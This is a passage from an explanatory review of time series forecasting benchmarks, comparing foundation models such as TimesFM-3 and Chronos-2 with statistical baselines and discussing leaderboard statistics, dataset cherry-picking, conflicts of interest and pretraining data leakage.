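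TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 scenarios. A statistical method had the lowest in the other 20, automatic ARIMA in ten of them. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than the average of ARIMA, ETS and Theta in 27 scenarios and significantly worse in three. It was significantly better than automatic ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in nine.

The larger difference was in how badly each method could fail. The table compares each method's error with that of the best method in the same scenario, so 1.00 means that it was the best:

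| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Where the worst result occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | seasonal ARIMA data, 200 values |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | seasonal ARIMA data, 24 values |
| Average of three | 1.11 | 3.00 | seasonal ARIMA data, 24 values |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | seasonal ARIMA data, 24 values |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | levelling growth, 48 values |
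| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | seasonal ARIMA data, 200 values |

Many of the worst failures occurred because automatic ARIMA and ETS had too little data to detect seasonality. The seasonal series repeat every 12 steps, so 24 values contain only two cycles, and the two methods almost never chose a seasonal model. Even on series generated by an ETS formula, automatic ETS had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for seasonal naive, which estimates no parameters. The result reversed with four or more cycles, when automatic ARIMA's error on the seasonal ARIMA data was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

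The same thing happened with the M4 series. When the researchers gave every method only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046 and automatic ARIMA 1.175. With the full history, the figures were 0.929 and 0.939. A benchmark with many short series will therefore favour foundation models, while one with long, regular monthly series will make foundation and statistical models look much closer in accuracy.

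This comparison wasn't fully equal either, because the researchers told the statistical methods the correct season length but gave TimesFM-3 only the raw values. When they also gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as a covariate, its error rose in seven of eight scenarios, so the missing information doesn't seem to explain ARIMA's advantage on seasonal data.

They also tried the reverse and made the statistical methods test for a season themselves, on series with more varied settings. The worst-case ratios of ARIMA (1.58) and TimesFM-3 (1.55) were then almost the same, although ARIMA hadn't improved. In the scenario with only 24 values, the test couldn't run, so seasonal naive no longer had the correct season length and was a weaker baseline. A worst-case ratio depends heavily on which baselines are included, and the researchers chose this summary after fixing their original plan.

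The error measure can also favour one kind of model, as the results on intermittent demand show. TimesFM-3 had a lower MASE than six methods designed for such data, but MASE favours forecasts near zero when most values are zero. Forecasting zero at every step gave a lower MASE than any of these seven methods. Most of the specialised methods forecast the mean, and as a group they did better when the researchers scored squared errors.

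Four other foundation models were less reliable than TimesFM-3 and, as a group, no better than automatic ARIMA. Their worst-case ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. TimesFM-3 was itself less reliable than automatic ARIMA at long horizons. In a second experiment with 48 steps, automatic ARIMA had the smaller worst-case ratio from step 25 onwards. On series that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step.

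Results on artificial series are a limited guide to results on real ones. The researchers used the ten most similar artificial series to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better on each M4 series, but the predictions were almost useless (a rank correlation of 0.06). They therefore added a small test on recent real data, forecasting 101 monthly US economic series for January 2025 to June 2026. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE (0.540), followed by the average of three methods (0.556) and TimesFM-3 (0.607). Much of TimesFM-3's deficit comes from a few series, such as short-term interest rates, and its difference from ARIMA isn't statistically significant.

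### How much local data does a simpler method need?

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how much training data a simpler method needs to overtake a foundation model. They compared six pretrained models, from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families, with seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and XGBoost on 30 datasets. The simpler methods learned from the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training data. The zero-shot models were not trained on the datasets but always received the full history up to their context limit.

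- On 16 datasets, the best foundation model was ahead at every amount of training data.
- On six, a simpler method had caught up by 5% of the data. These are mostly smooth series, such as exchange rates and river flow, where simple extrapolation is hard to beat.
- On eight, a simpler method needed 20% or more. On two of these the foundation model was ahead again with all the data.

The foundation models outperformed the simpler methods on 18 of 30 datasets, even when the simpler methods had all the training data. Some margins were large. On pedestrian counts, the best foundation model had a MASE of 0.381, compared with 1.291 for the best simpler method. On monthly series from the M3 competition, ARIMA did better, with a MASE of 0.602 compared with 2.061 for the best foundation model.

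But several choices worked against the simpler methods. Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and ETS to at most 200 recent values and limited the season length to 24 steps. For 15-minute electricity data, 200 values cover just over two days, and a 24-step season means the models fitted a six-hour cycle instead of a daily one. For weekly illness counts, they fitted a 24-week cycle instead of a yearly one. These settings affect at least three of the 16 datasets on which foundation models always won. This is the kind of weak baseline that Hyndman complains about, although better settings might not have changed the winner.

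Jerome and Simon also reserved the 20% of each series just before the test period as context, so the simpler methods were not trained on it. The comparison takes the best of six foundation models on each dataset but the best of only four simpler methods. Both are chosen after the results are known, so a forecaster who had to commit to one model in advance would do worse.

The evidence is also limited, even though it covers 30 datasets. Each dataset contributes only one series, and for collections such as M4 that series is an average of many. Each series has at most five test windows, so each model made at most 150 forecasts. Three of the 16 clear wins had margins below 5%.

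For series with a noticeable seasonal pattern and fewer than 700 training values, Jerome and Simon suggest starting with a foundation model, without further training. Ten datasets met these conditions. With less than 20% of the history, the simpler methods lost to the foundation model on four of them and couldn't be fitted on the other six. With the full history, the foundation model was still ahead on six of the ten. For other series, a dataset's length, seasonality and noise didn't predict which kind of model would win, so Jerome and Simon recommend a small trial.

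Local training did little to help the foundation models. Jerome and Simon tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The best fine-tuned model was more than 5% better than the best zero-shot model on three datasets and more than 5% worse on 11. The largest losses were on short series, where its error was up to 52% higher. Not having trained on the test dataset is therefore less of a handicap for a foundation model than one might expect, at least with this method of fine-tuning.

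### What a foundation model's score measures

Two foundation models usually differ in pretraining data and training method as well as in architecture. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond the leaderboard* that researchers compare these complete systems but interpret the results as showing which architecture is better.

Wen and colleagues designed their experiment with a plain transformer to show how much the other ingredients matter. The model cuts a series into patches of 16 values, passes them through 20 standard transformer layers and outputs the quantiles for every future step at once. None of these parts is new. They pretrained the model on GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection, plus 10 million synthetic series and 4 million mixtures of real series, after removing everything that overlapped with the test data.

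The plain transformer's CRPS on GIFT-Eval was 0.995 times that of Chronos-2, 0.985 times that of TimesFM-2.5 and 0.995 times that of Timer-S1, a much larger model. To judge these small differences, Wen and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark's datasets and recalculated the ratios. All the resulting 95% intervals include 1, so the benchmark results don't show a clear difference between the plain transformer and any of the three.

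They then changed one ingredient at a time. These are some of the effects on relative CRPS:

| Change | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add synthetic and mixed series to the real ones | 0.542 | 0.483 | 11% |
| Hide long stretches in training instead of scattered patches | 0.514 | 0.480 | 7% |
| Lengthen the context from 2,048 to 8,192 values | 0.500 | 0.480 | 4% |
| Replace a small convolutional network with a small transformer | 0.555 | 0.509 | 8% |
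| Replace a small MLP-Mixer (a simple feed-forward design) with a small transformer | 0.518 | 0.509 | 2% |

A small transformer, an MLP-Mixer and a recurrent-style network called Mamba2 scored within 2% of each other when they had the same data and training method. Their scores were also close to those of Moirai 2.0 (0.516) and Toto (0.517), which have specialised designs. Architecture does matter, since the convolutional network did clearly worse, but one foundation model's lead of a few percent over another could easily come from better data or a longer context.

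Wen and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They tested changes to masking and context length starting from a version whose pretraining data overlapped with 23 of the 97 tasks. The experiment shows that a plain transformer can match specialised models, but the special designs may still add something. Training Chronos-2's architecture with the same data and method would test that directly, but Wen and colleagues didn't do this for any of the leading models.

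*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* finds that zero-shot accuracy depends strongly on which domains the pretraining data covered. A model can therefore lead on a benchmark because its developers happened to collect more series like the benchmark's.

### When the benchmark's makers also build models

GIFT-Eval and Moirai both come from Salesforce and share several authors. Oleksandr Shchur and Abdul Fatir Ansari of Amazon worked on both fev-bench and Chronos-2. The BasicTS team developed several of the networks it compares, and at least one person worked on both the TIME benchmark and Toto. Two developers of StatsForecast, the library behind many ARIMA and ETS baselines, also created TimeGPT, a commercial foundation model.

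This has ordinary reasons, since people who build forecasting models need good tests and have the computing power to run them. There is no sign that the owners have pushed their own models to the top. In Salesforce's original experiments, PatchTST ranked ahead of Moirai, and in 2026 Moirai 2.0 trails models from Google, IBM and Amazon on GIFT-Eval.

A conflict of interest could have subtler effects, though. A benchmark's makers choose the datasets, horizons and error measure before anyone else can take part, and they may naturally choose the kind of forecasting they have been working on. They also know the data better than outsiders. Even researchers without a benchmark of their own can present the same result differently in different places. Wen and colleagues, several of whom work at IBM, report in a Red Hat magazine article that their model outperformed TimesFM-2.5 by a small margin, while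 their paper treats the difference as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Open code and data make the technical side of the comparison easier to check. The M4 organisers had released the entrants' forecasts, so the Alexandria researchers could recalculate the published scores and add models that didn't exist in 2018. They found the faulty ETS baseline by running the same series through a second open implementation. Outsiders can do the same with GIFT-Eval's splits and scoring code, and can submit a stronger statistical baseline if they think the current ones are too weak. But open code doesn't change who selected the tasks or show how many versions a developer tried before submitting one.

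## How much does a lead on a leaderboard mean?

Even when a benchmark treats all models fairly, first place may not mean much. A leaderboard reduces dozens of results per model to one score, and very different sets of results can produce the same score. A lead can also be so small that a slightly different choice of tasks would have reversed it.

### What an average hides

Suppose two models have these relative scores on three tasks:

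| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Model A leads clearly on the geometric mean, but its lead comes entirely from task 1. On tasks 2 and 3, B has the lower error and A is no better than seasonal naive. A is therefore the better choice for data that resemble task 1, and B for data that resemble task 2 or 3.

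### Win rate and skill score

fev-bench has 100 tasks, 46 of them with covariates, and gives each model two overall scores. The win rate is the probability that a model has a lower error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. With $R$ tasks, $M$ models and $E_{rj}$ as the error of model $j$ on task $r$, it is

$$\text{win rate}_j = \frac{1}{R(M-1)} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \sum_{k \neq j} \left( \mathbf{1}\{E_{rj} < E_{rk}\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{E_{rj} = E_{rk}\} \right)$$

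If A and B were the only models on the leaderboard, A's win rate would be 33% and B's 67%.

Shchur and colleagues show that win rate puts models in the same order as average rank, because it equals $1 - (\text{average rank} - 1)/(M - 1)$, where $M$ is the number of models. The system that led GIFT-Eval in September 2026, with an average rank of about 15 among 128 entries, therefore had a win rate of about 89%. Elo ratings also give the same order if every model runs on every task. None of the three measures reflects how much the models differ in accuracy, and all three depend on which other models have entered.

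The skill score measures how far a model reduces the error of seasonal naive, here written as model $\beta$:

$$\text{skill}_j = 1 - \exp\left( \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log \operatorname{clip}\left( \frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}};\ 0.01,\ 100 \right) \right)$$

Apart from the clipping, this is 1 minus the geometric mean that GIFT-Eval uses, so A has a skill score of 42% and B 20%. Clipping replaces any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100. Without the lower limit, a perfect forecast on one task would make the geometric mean zero, however bad the model was on the others. The upper limit reduces the effect of a forecast that diverges. If a model has the worst possible ratio on one task out of 100, its overall relative error is only 4.7% higher than if it had tied with seasonal naive on that task. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, fev-bench gives it seasonal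 naive's score.

The two scores can disagree. These are some of the probabilistic results that Shchur and colleagues report for 21 models:

| Model | Kind | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | foundation | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | foundation | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | foundation | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| Toto-1.0 | foundation | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | foundation | 69.7% | 41.5% |
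| TFT | trained | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| Statistical ensemble | statistical | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| Automatic ETS | statistical | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| LightGBM | decision trees | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Seasonal naive | baseline | 19.6% | 0.0% |

Automatic ETS beats its rivals slightly more often than LightGBM does. But its average error is 27% higher than seasonal naive's, while LightGBM's is 21% lower. ETS must fail very badly on some tasks, even after clipping. A user who has to forecast thousands of series without checking the results would be better off with LightGBM.

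A third measure, improvability, is the average gap between a model and the best model on each task. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 3.6% for Chronos-2 on the probabilistic score and 10.4% for the next best model, TiRex. Chronos-2 is therefore usually close to the best even where it doesn't win.

### Resampling the tasks

Shchur and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to check whether a lead depends on the particular 100 tasks in the benchmark. They draw 100 tasks from it at random with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. They then recalculate the comparison between two models on this set and repeat the procedure 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

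On the original three tasks, model A's error is 27% lower than model B's. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three tasks from these with replacement. Eight of the draws leave out task 1, and in those A's error is 25% higher than B's. In the one draw that contains task 1 three times, A's error is 75% lower. The interval for A's skill relative to B therefore runs from −25% to 75%. It includes zero, so these three tasks can't establish which model is better on average.

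A pairwise win rate works the same way, except that the neutral value is 50%. If one model beats another on 58 of 100 tasks, the interval runs from about 48% to 68%. This includes 50%, so the benchmark doesn't show which model is better. A model has to win about 60 tasks before the whole interval is above 50%. Even then, it loses on the other 40, so the other model could still do better on a user's own data.

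One model can be significantly better than another even when the separate intervals for their scores overlap. Chronos-2's skill score has an interval of 42.9% to 52.2%, and TiRex's has one of 38.1% to 47.5%, but much of each interval's width comes from variation in which tasks are drawn. A draw with many series that are hard to improve on lowers both scores together. The paired bootstrap removes this shared variation by comparing the models on the same draw each time. Ansari and colleagues also compared the models task by task with a Wilcoxon test, which takes into account which model wins and how the sizes of the differences rank. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 was significantly better than every model they compared it with, including TiRex. On GIFT-Eval and another benchmark, some of its leads weren't significant.

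### Which leading models can fev-bench separate?

In the published fev-bench comparison, Chronos-2 is clearly ahead of all other models, but the results don't show whether TiRex or TimesFM-2.5 is better. Shchur and colleagues say that either could come second with a different set or weighting of tasks.

Newer models have since joined the leaderboard. Meyer and colleagues report a skill score of 48.7% for TimesFM-3 and 46.7% for their own t0-beta, with Chronos-2 between them. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares 29 methods and also ranks TimesFM-3 first, followed by two versions of Chronos-2, then TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0.

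Sikder and Pillutla estimated how large a gap has to be before a leaderboard can resolve it, and compared this with the typical gap between leading entries:

| Leaderboard and score | Smallest gap it can resolve | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| fev-bench, win rate | 7.5 points | 2.1 points |
| fev-bench, skill score | about 3.2% of error | about 0.8% of error |
| fev-bench-mini (20 of the tasks), win rate | 15.3 points | 2.2 points |
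| Chronos Benchmark II, average rank | 4.2 places | 0.2 places |

By this standard, the leaderboard can't separate TimesFM-3 from Chronos-2, because TimesFM-3's error is only about 2.7% lower. Its error is about 3.8% lower than t0-beta's, which is just enough to separate those two. Chronos-2 and t0-beta are only about 1% apart. A single threshold is a rough guide, since some pairs of models differ more consistently than others. The pairwise intervals on the live leaderboard are a better test for a particular pair.

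A new entry can also change how existing models rank by win rate. In mid-October 2026, ChakraTS was second with a win rate of 85.39% and TimesFM-3 was third with 85.26%. After a model called timeh2o-v1-tiny joined, ChakraTS fell to 84.66% and TimesFM-3 to 84.91%, so they swapped places. The new model had beaten ChakraTS on more tasks than it beat TimesFM-3, and nobody had rerun either of the older models. Sikder and Pillutla replayed 30 updates of fev-bench and found two that reversed a pair in the top ten in this way. The skill score had no such reversals, because it compares every model with the same fixed baseline.

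### What the intervals leave out

The bootstrap treats the 100 tasks as independent, but many are related. ERCOT, a set of eight electricity series, provides four tasks because the benchmark includes the same series at hourly, daily, weekly and monthly frequency. British COVID data provide six tasks, and BOOMLET, a collection of server-monitoring data, provides 15. The 100 tasks come from roughly 40 sources. A model that suits one BOOMLET task will probably suit others, so 15 wins there are weaker evidence than 15 wins on unrelated data.

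If all tasks from the same source favoured the same model by the same amount, the 100 tasks would contain about as much information as 20 unrelated ones, and the intervals would have to be about twice as wide. The real effect is probably smaller, because hourly and monthly versions of a series can behave very differently. Drawing whole sources instead of single tasks would give a more cautious interval. GIFT-Eval has the same problem and adds another, since 21 of its dataset-frequency combinations appear at three horizons each.

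Shchur and colleagues tested whether the mixture of tasks affects the ranking. When they gave each domain or each group of frequencies the same total weight, the order stayed nearly the same. The clearest change was that the statistical ensemble overtook TFT when frequency groups had equal weight (win rates of 52.7% and 45.5%), presumably because weekly and lower-frequency data then counted for more. Qiao and colleagues found on TIME that changing the level at which scores are averaged can also reorder models. Reweighting or resampling can't measure how a model would do on kinds of data the benchmark doesn't contain.

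Variation between training runs is a separate problem. fev-bench trains TFT and PatchTST separately for each task, so lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out over 100 tasks, and the bootstrap captures some of the variation that remains. A foundation model uses the same weights for all tasks, so a lucky pretraining run can raise its scores across the whole benchmark, and resampling tasks can't detect that. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use those weights, but anyone claiming that one architecture or training method is better than another needs several pretraining runs of each.

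A leaderboard with 29 models has 406 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about 20 pairs would look different at the 95% level by chance. So a single significant pair, chosen after seeing the whole table, is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the leader's intervals against all its rivals exclude 50%, as Chronos-2's did in the original comparison.

### Choosing datasets that suit a model

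The bootstrap simulates an impartial choice of tasks, but researchers who introduce a new model usually choose their own datasets, typically only three to six. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice can improve a model's ranking. They tested seven classical methods and six neural networks on 13 datasets (their table lists 14), including parts of the M3, M4 and M5 competitions, tourism data and two ETT series. They ranked the models by a symmetric version of the MAPE and then, for each model, looked for the small group of datasets on which it ranked highest.

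| Datasets chosen | Models that can come first | Models that can reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated | 77% |

With four chosen datasets, six of the 13 models could come first and ten could reach the top three. Informer could still come first with five datasets, and TCN, a convolutional network, with six, although the ranks of both varied widely over the full collection. ETS and the neural network NHITS had the best median ranks. ETS's ranks varied less than NHITS's, but it came 12th on one dataset.

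These percentages are worst cases and don't show how often researchers cherry-pick, because Roque and colleagues searched for the datasets that made each model look best. Selection can also be unintentional, for instance when researchers develop a model on ETT data and then test it on similar datasets, and Roque and colleagues count this as cherry-picking too. They estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

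A unified benchmark takes the choice of tasks away from a model's developers if they report the complete score, but the benchmark's makers still make that choice, and even a careful selection affects the ranking. fev-bench-mini, a 20-task subset of fev-bench, is meant to represent all 100 tasks, but TabPFN-TS ranks second by skill score on the subset and fourth on the full benchmark. Developers can also choose which benchmark to advertise. In November 2026, the foundation model Timestral was 11th on GIFT-Eval, fourth on fev-bench and third on TIME.

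### Three tests of a lead

Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards from several fields of machine learning and asked how often the model with the better average also has the advantages that people expect from a "state-of-the-art" model. For each pair of models, Oh applied three tests to the one with the better average:

- **Effect size** is the average difference in error divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks. A lead fails if this is 0.2 or less, which means that the difference is small compared with how much it varies from task to task.
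- **Win rate** is the share of tasks on which the leader has the lower error. A lead fails at 60% or less.
- **Breakdown point** is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse the order, starting with the leader's best ones. A lead fails at 20% or less.

The three tests require about the same lead when a model wins and loses by equal margins. If such a model wins 60 of 100 tasks and loses 40, removing 20 of its wins produces a tie, so its breakdown point is 20%, and its effect size is almost exactly 0.2. The tests give different answers only when differences are much larger on some tasks than on others, as they are for Model A in the example above. Its effect size is about 0.14 and its win rate is 33%, so it fails both of those tests. It passes the breakdown-point test only because removing a single task already means removing 33% of them.

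The time series leaderboard in Oh's analysis is TSFM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for foundation models. Oh used 14 models and 18 of its datasets, and counted each of four horizons as a separate task, which gave 91 pairs of models and 72 tasks. These are the shares of pairs in which the lead failed:

| Test | With MAE | With MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 28.6% | 55.0% |
| Win rate | 46.2% | 60.4% |
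| Breakdown point | 57.1% | 74.7% |
| At least one of the three | 61.5% | 74.7% |

The two shares of pairs that failed at least one test were the highest among the ten leaderboards. Failures are more common with MSE because a few datasets with large errors can dominate the average. In 45% of the pairs, the model with the better average MSE won at most half of the tasks.

However, the results for TSFM-Bench probably overstate the problem for GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Oh's comparison takes the plain average of the errors, so datasets on which all models have large errors count most. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench reduce the influence of these datasets by dividing each model's error by that of seasonal naive and taking a geometric mean. Oh also compared all pairs of models, many of which may be about equally good. A narrow lead between two such models should not be expected to hold up, and the leaderboard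 is misleading only if someone presents that lead as showing that one model is clearly better.

Oh considers the objection that an average is enough for practical decisions, and accepts that an average helps people find good models. It does seem to be enough for a company that forecasts many kinds of series with a single model, if its mix of series resembles the benchmark's. The average can even be the better guide for such a company, since A's large gain on one task may be worth more than B's small gains on two. But a hospital that forecasts only admissions needs to know which model is best on that kind of data. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench publish results for each task, so the hospital can look at the relevant tasks, though a handful is rarely enough to tell the leading models apart.

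Oh also answers the objection that more tasks would solve the problem, arguing that tasks in a benchmark are rarely independent. Oh's example is MMLU, a 57-subject test of language models. Among its top 20 models, the share of fragile leads was 30% with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. But this increase doesn't show that the subjects are dependent. If one model is better on 55% of all possible tasks, its win rate will approach 55% as the benchmark grows, so it will keep failing a test that requires more than 60%, even if every task is independent.

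More tasks help to establish which model is better on average. The full fev-bench can resolve gaps half as large as its 20-task version can, but uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. Fev-bench can now resolve a gap of 7.5 points, while the typical gap between leading models is 2.1. To resolve that gap, it would need about 13 times as many tasks, or roughly 1,300, and they would have to be no more closely related to one another than the present ones are.

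## Have pretrained models already seen the test data?

Resampling the tasks can't show whether a model was pretrained on the test data. The risk of overlap is highest for foundation models, because their developers collect millions of public series and benchmark designers draw on many of the same sources. A model that has trained on the test data may score well partly because it memorized them, in which case it would do worse on a user's own series.

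### Three kinds of leakage

Suppose a benchmark tests models on the ridership of a metro line in October 2024. A pretrained model could have an unfair advantage in three ways:

- **Test values.** Its pretraining data include the line's ridership for October, so it may simply have memorised the answers.
- **Earlier values of the same series.** Its pretraining data include the line's ridership up to September. It hasn't seen the answers, but it has learned this line's habits, so its forecast is no longer zero-shot. Networks such as PatchTST are supposed to train on these values, so the advantage is unfair only if the developer presents the pretrained model as zero-shot.
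- **Other series from the same period.** Its pretraining data include no metro ridership at all, but they do include bus ridership for October. If a storm kept people at home in the middle of the month, the bus data contain the drop that the model has to forecast for the metro.

A chronological split within each series prevents only the leakage of test values, and only if every developer respects it. It does not address the bus data, because no metro value crosses the cut-off.

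### How much do training and test data overlap?

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) traced the datasets used with 22 foundation models. Of the 401 datasets it found, only 6%, or about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Only these could support a zero-shot comparison of all 22 models.

This doesn't mean that 94% of test data have leaked, because the 401 include datasets that developers used only for pretraining. A dataset is also ruled out if even one model used it, including a model that trained only on the earlier part of a series. Two models can still be compared fairly on any dataset that neither has trained on. But a leaderboard with dozens of entries needs datasets that are new to all of them, and each new model can leave fewer of these.

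Australian Electricity Demand, a dataset from the Monash archive, shows how this happens. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on it, Moirai was trained on its earlier part and tested on the rest, and Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot. Each choice was reasonable, but together they make the dataset useless for comparing the five models.

Overlaps are also hard to find, because researchers rename, rescale and resample public data. The Monash archive's "Elecdemand" is part of Australian Electricity Demand divided by 1,000. One set of electricity customers appears as "Electricity" in some collections and as "ECL" in another. Two ride-hailing datasets have the same name and cite the same source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. The pretraining data for Chronos include solar power data from all US states at five-minute and hourly intervals, while GIFT-Eval tests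 on the Alabama part at four frequencies. The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the connection and left the solar data out as a precaution, but the TiRex team found it hard to verify that the copies were the same.

### Moirai with and without the overlap

Aksu and colleagues measured the effect of overlap by comparing the original Moirai, which had seen some of the test data, with the version that they had retrained on their clean corpus. The comparison covers nine combinations of dataset and frequency, from five sources. These are some of the relative CRPS values for the largest version:

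| Dataset | Horizon | Original, with overlap | Retrained, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle (traffic), 5 minutes | short | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | medium | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| | long | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| M_DENSE (traffic), hourly | short | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| | long | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| SZ Taxi, 15 minutes | short | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | medium | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | long | 0.38 | 0.38 |
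| Loop Seattle, daily | short | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Restaurant, daily | short | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hierarchical Sales, daily | short | 0.25 | 0.24 |

On the first two datasets, the version with overlap has 22% to 53% less error. On the others, the two versions are almost equal, or the retrained one is slightly better. Aksu and colleagues conclude that leakage usually helps and that it helps more at longer horizons, which is true of the two datasets with large effects but not of the taxi data.

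Overlap may not explain the whole difference, because the rest of the pretraining data changed too. The M_DENSE results look especially doubtful because the large retrained model did unusually badly on the long task, which exaggerates the apparent benefit of leakage. Its relative CRPS there was 0.45, compared with 0.33 for the small retrained model and 0.26 for the middle-sized one. For the middle-sized model, the version with overlap had only 15% less error on that task (0.22 against 0.26).

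The five-minute Loop Seattle data are better evidence. On the medium and long tasks, the version with overlap has about 7% lower error for the small model, 33% to 40% lower for the middle-sized one and 39% to 52% lower for the large one. Memorisation would be expected to produce this pattern, since a larger network can store more of its training data.

Meyer and colleagues summarised the same experiment with the MAPE instead and found that overlap lowered the relative MAPE by an average of 8 percentage points on short tasks, 15 on medium ones and 29 on long ones. These averages cover only four of the nine combinations and leave out all the daily data, where overlap hardly mattered. They also include an apparent copying error in the original results, where the medium and long figures for hourly Loop Seattle are identical to the short and medium figures for M_DENSE. Removing the duplicates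 changes the averages only slightly, to 17 points for medium tasks and 30 for long ones.

A few contaminated datasets change a leaderboard score only slightly, but the gaps between the leading models are also small. If the large retrained Moirai had the original Moirai's scores on all the overlapping tasks except the two duplicated ones, its relative CRPS over GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks would be about 3% lower. In the September 2026 comparison, TimesFM-3 led the next pretrained model by 2.4%.

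Other evidence also suggests that the effect varies a lot. *Super-Linear* (2025) introduces a lightweight pretrained model that combines linear forecasters, and reports results from retraining it without the three datasets that its training data shared with GIFT-Eval. The scores changed very little, and not always for the worse. Such a simple model probably can't memorise much, so this is consistent with the small effect on the smallest Moirai.

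Meyer and colleagues found that a 2024 benchmark had unintentionally included three datasets from the pretraining data of TimesFM and two other models. They report that the exposed models had a mean squared error "47% - 184% lower" than the best unexposed ones. An error can't be 184% lower, so they presumably mean that the unexposed models' errors were that much higher. On the benchmark's other datasets, the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14%. Because the two comparisons involve different models and different data, they can't show whether the larger gap came from leakage or from the exposed models simply being better at forecasting those three datasets.

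### What other series can reveal

Meyer and colleagues describe a real experiment from 2024 that is close to the metro example. Rodrigo and Ortiz used ridership data from Madrid's metro, buses and trains, along with road traffic data. They trained two models on the non-metro series, one with data up to the start of the metro test period and the other with data up to its end. The mean absolute error on the metro was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, which is 43% lower.

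This is close to the worst case, because nearly all the training series moved together with the metro. In a foundation model's pretraining data, a few related series would be mixed with millions of unrelated ones. Meyer and colleagues therefore tried a version with a smaller share of related series, using the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei. One version of the model was trained on index data up to December 2019 and the other on index data up to December 2020. Both then forecast the American S&P 500, which was in neither model's training data.

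Up to 1 May 2020, the version that had seen the crash in other countries had an average error of 190 index points, compared with 217 for the other version. It was better in eight of ten training runs, though two of those runs account for more than half of the average improvement. For the rest of the test period, the two versions had nearly the same average error (108.7 and 108.3).

The result fits indirect leakage, but the version with overlap may instead have learned what crashes generally look like. That is legitimate knowledge, which it could also have gained from data on the 2008 crisis. The version without overlap had index data only from 2015 to 2019, which included no market crash of this kind. Adding data from 2008 to both training sets would help to separate the two explanations. The researchers also tuned the two versions on different validation periods, so their settings may differ.

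It's also unclear how often a foundation model could use such information. Many receive only past values, without dates, so to use what it learned from the buses, a model would have to identify October 2024 from the shape of the metro's recent ridership. This is easier just after the start of a pandemic than in an ordinary week. Meyer and colleagues suspect that large models are more vulnerable than their small transformer because they can memorise more, but acknowledge that the size of the effect in real foundation models is largely unknown.

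Researchers also disagree about whether training on the same series at another frequency counts as leakage. If a model has trained on hourly electricity demand and is tested on daily demand, the daily values are sums or averages of hourly values it has already seen. Meyer and colleagues count this as indirect leakage. Shchur and colleagues don't count it as leakage on fev-bench, so a model trained on the hourly version of a dataset can still count as zero-shot on the daily version.

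### Clean corpora, declarations and new data

GIFT-Eval's pretraining corpus leaves out GIFT-Eval's own test data but includes some of fev-bench's, namely the M5 retail sales, the Favorita store sales and the wind power data from KDD Cup 2022. A developer who uses the corpus to avoid leakage on GIFT-Eval can therefore cause it on fev-bench. Indirect leakage is also possible on GIFT-Eval itself, because the corpus includes daily data on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic and one of the test datasets contains COVID-19 deaths. Nobody seems to have tested whether the movement data helps a model forecast the deaths.

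Both benchmarks also depend on developers to declare overlaps. GIFT-Eval has one leakage flag per entry, while fev-bench requires developers to report overlaps task by task. They must declare a task if they trained on any part of its dataset at the same frequency, including the part before the test period. Under this rule, Moirai 2.0's use of GIFT-Eval's training data counts as leakage, although its model card describes those data as "non-leaking historical context".

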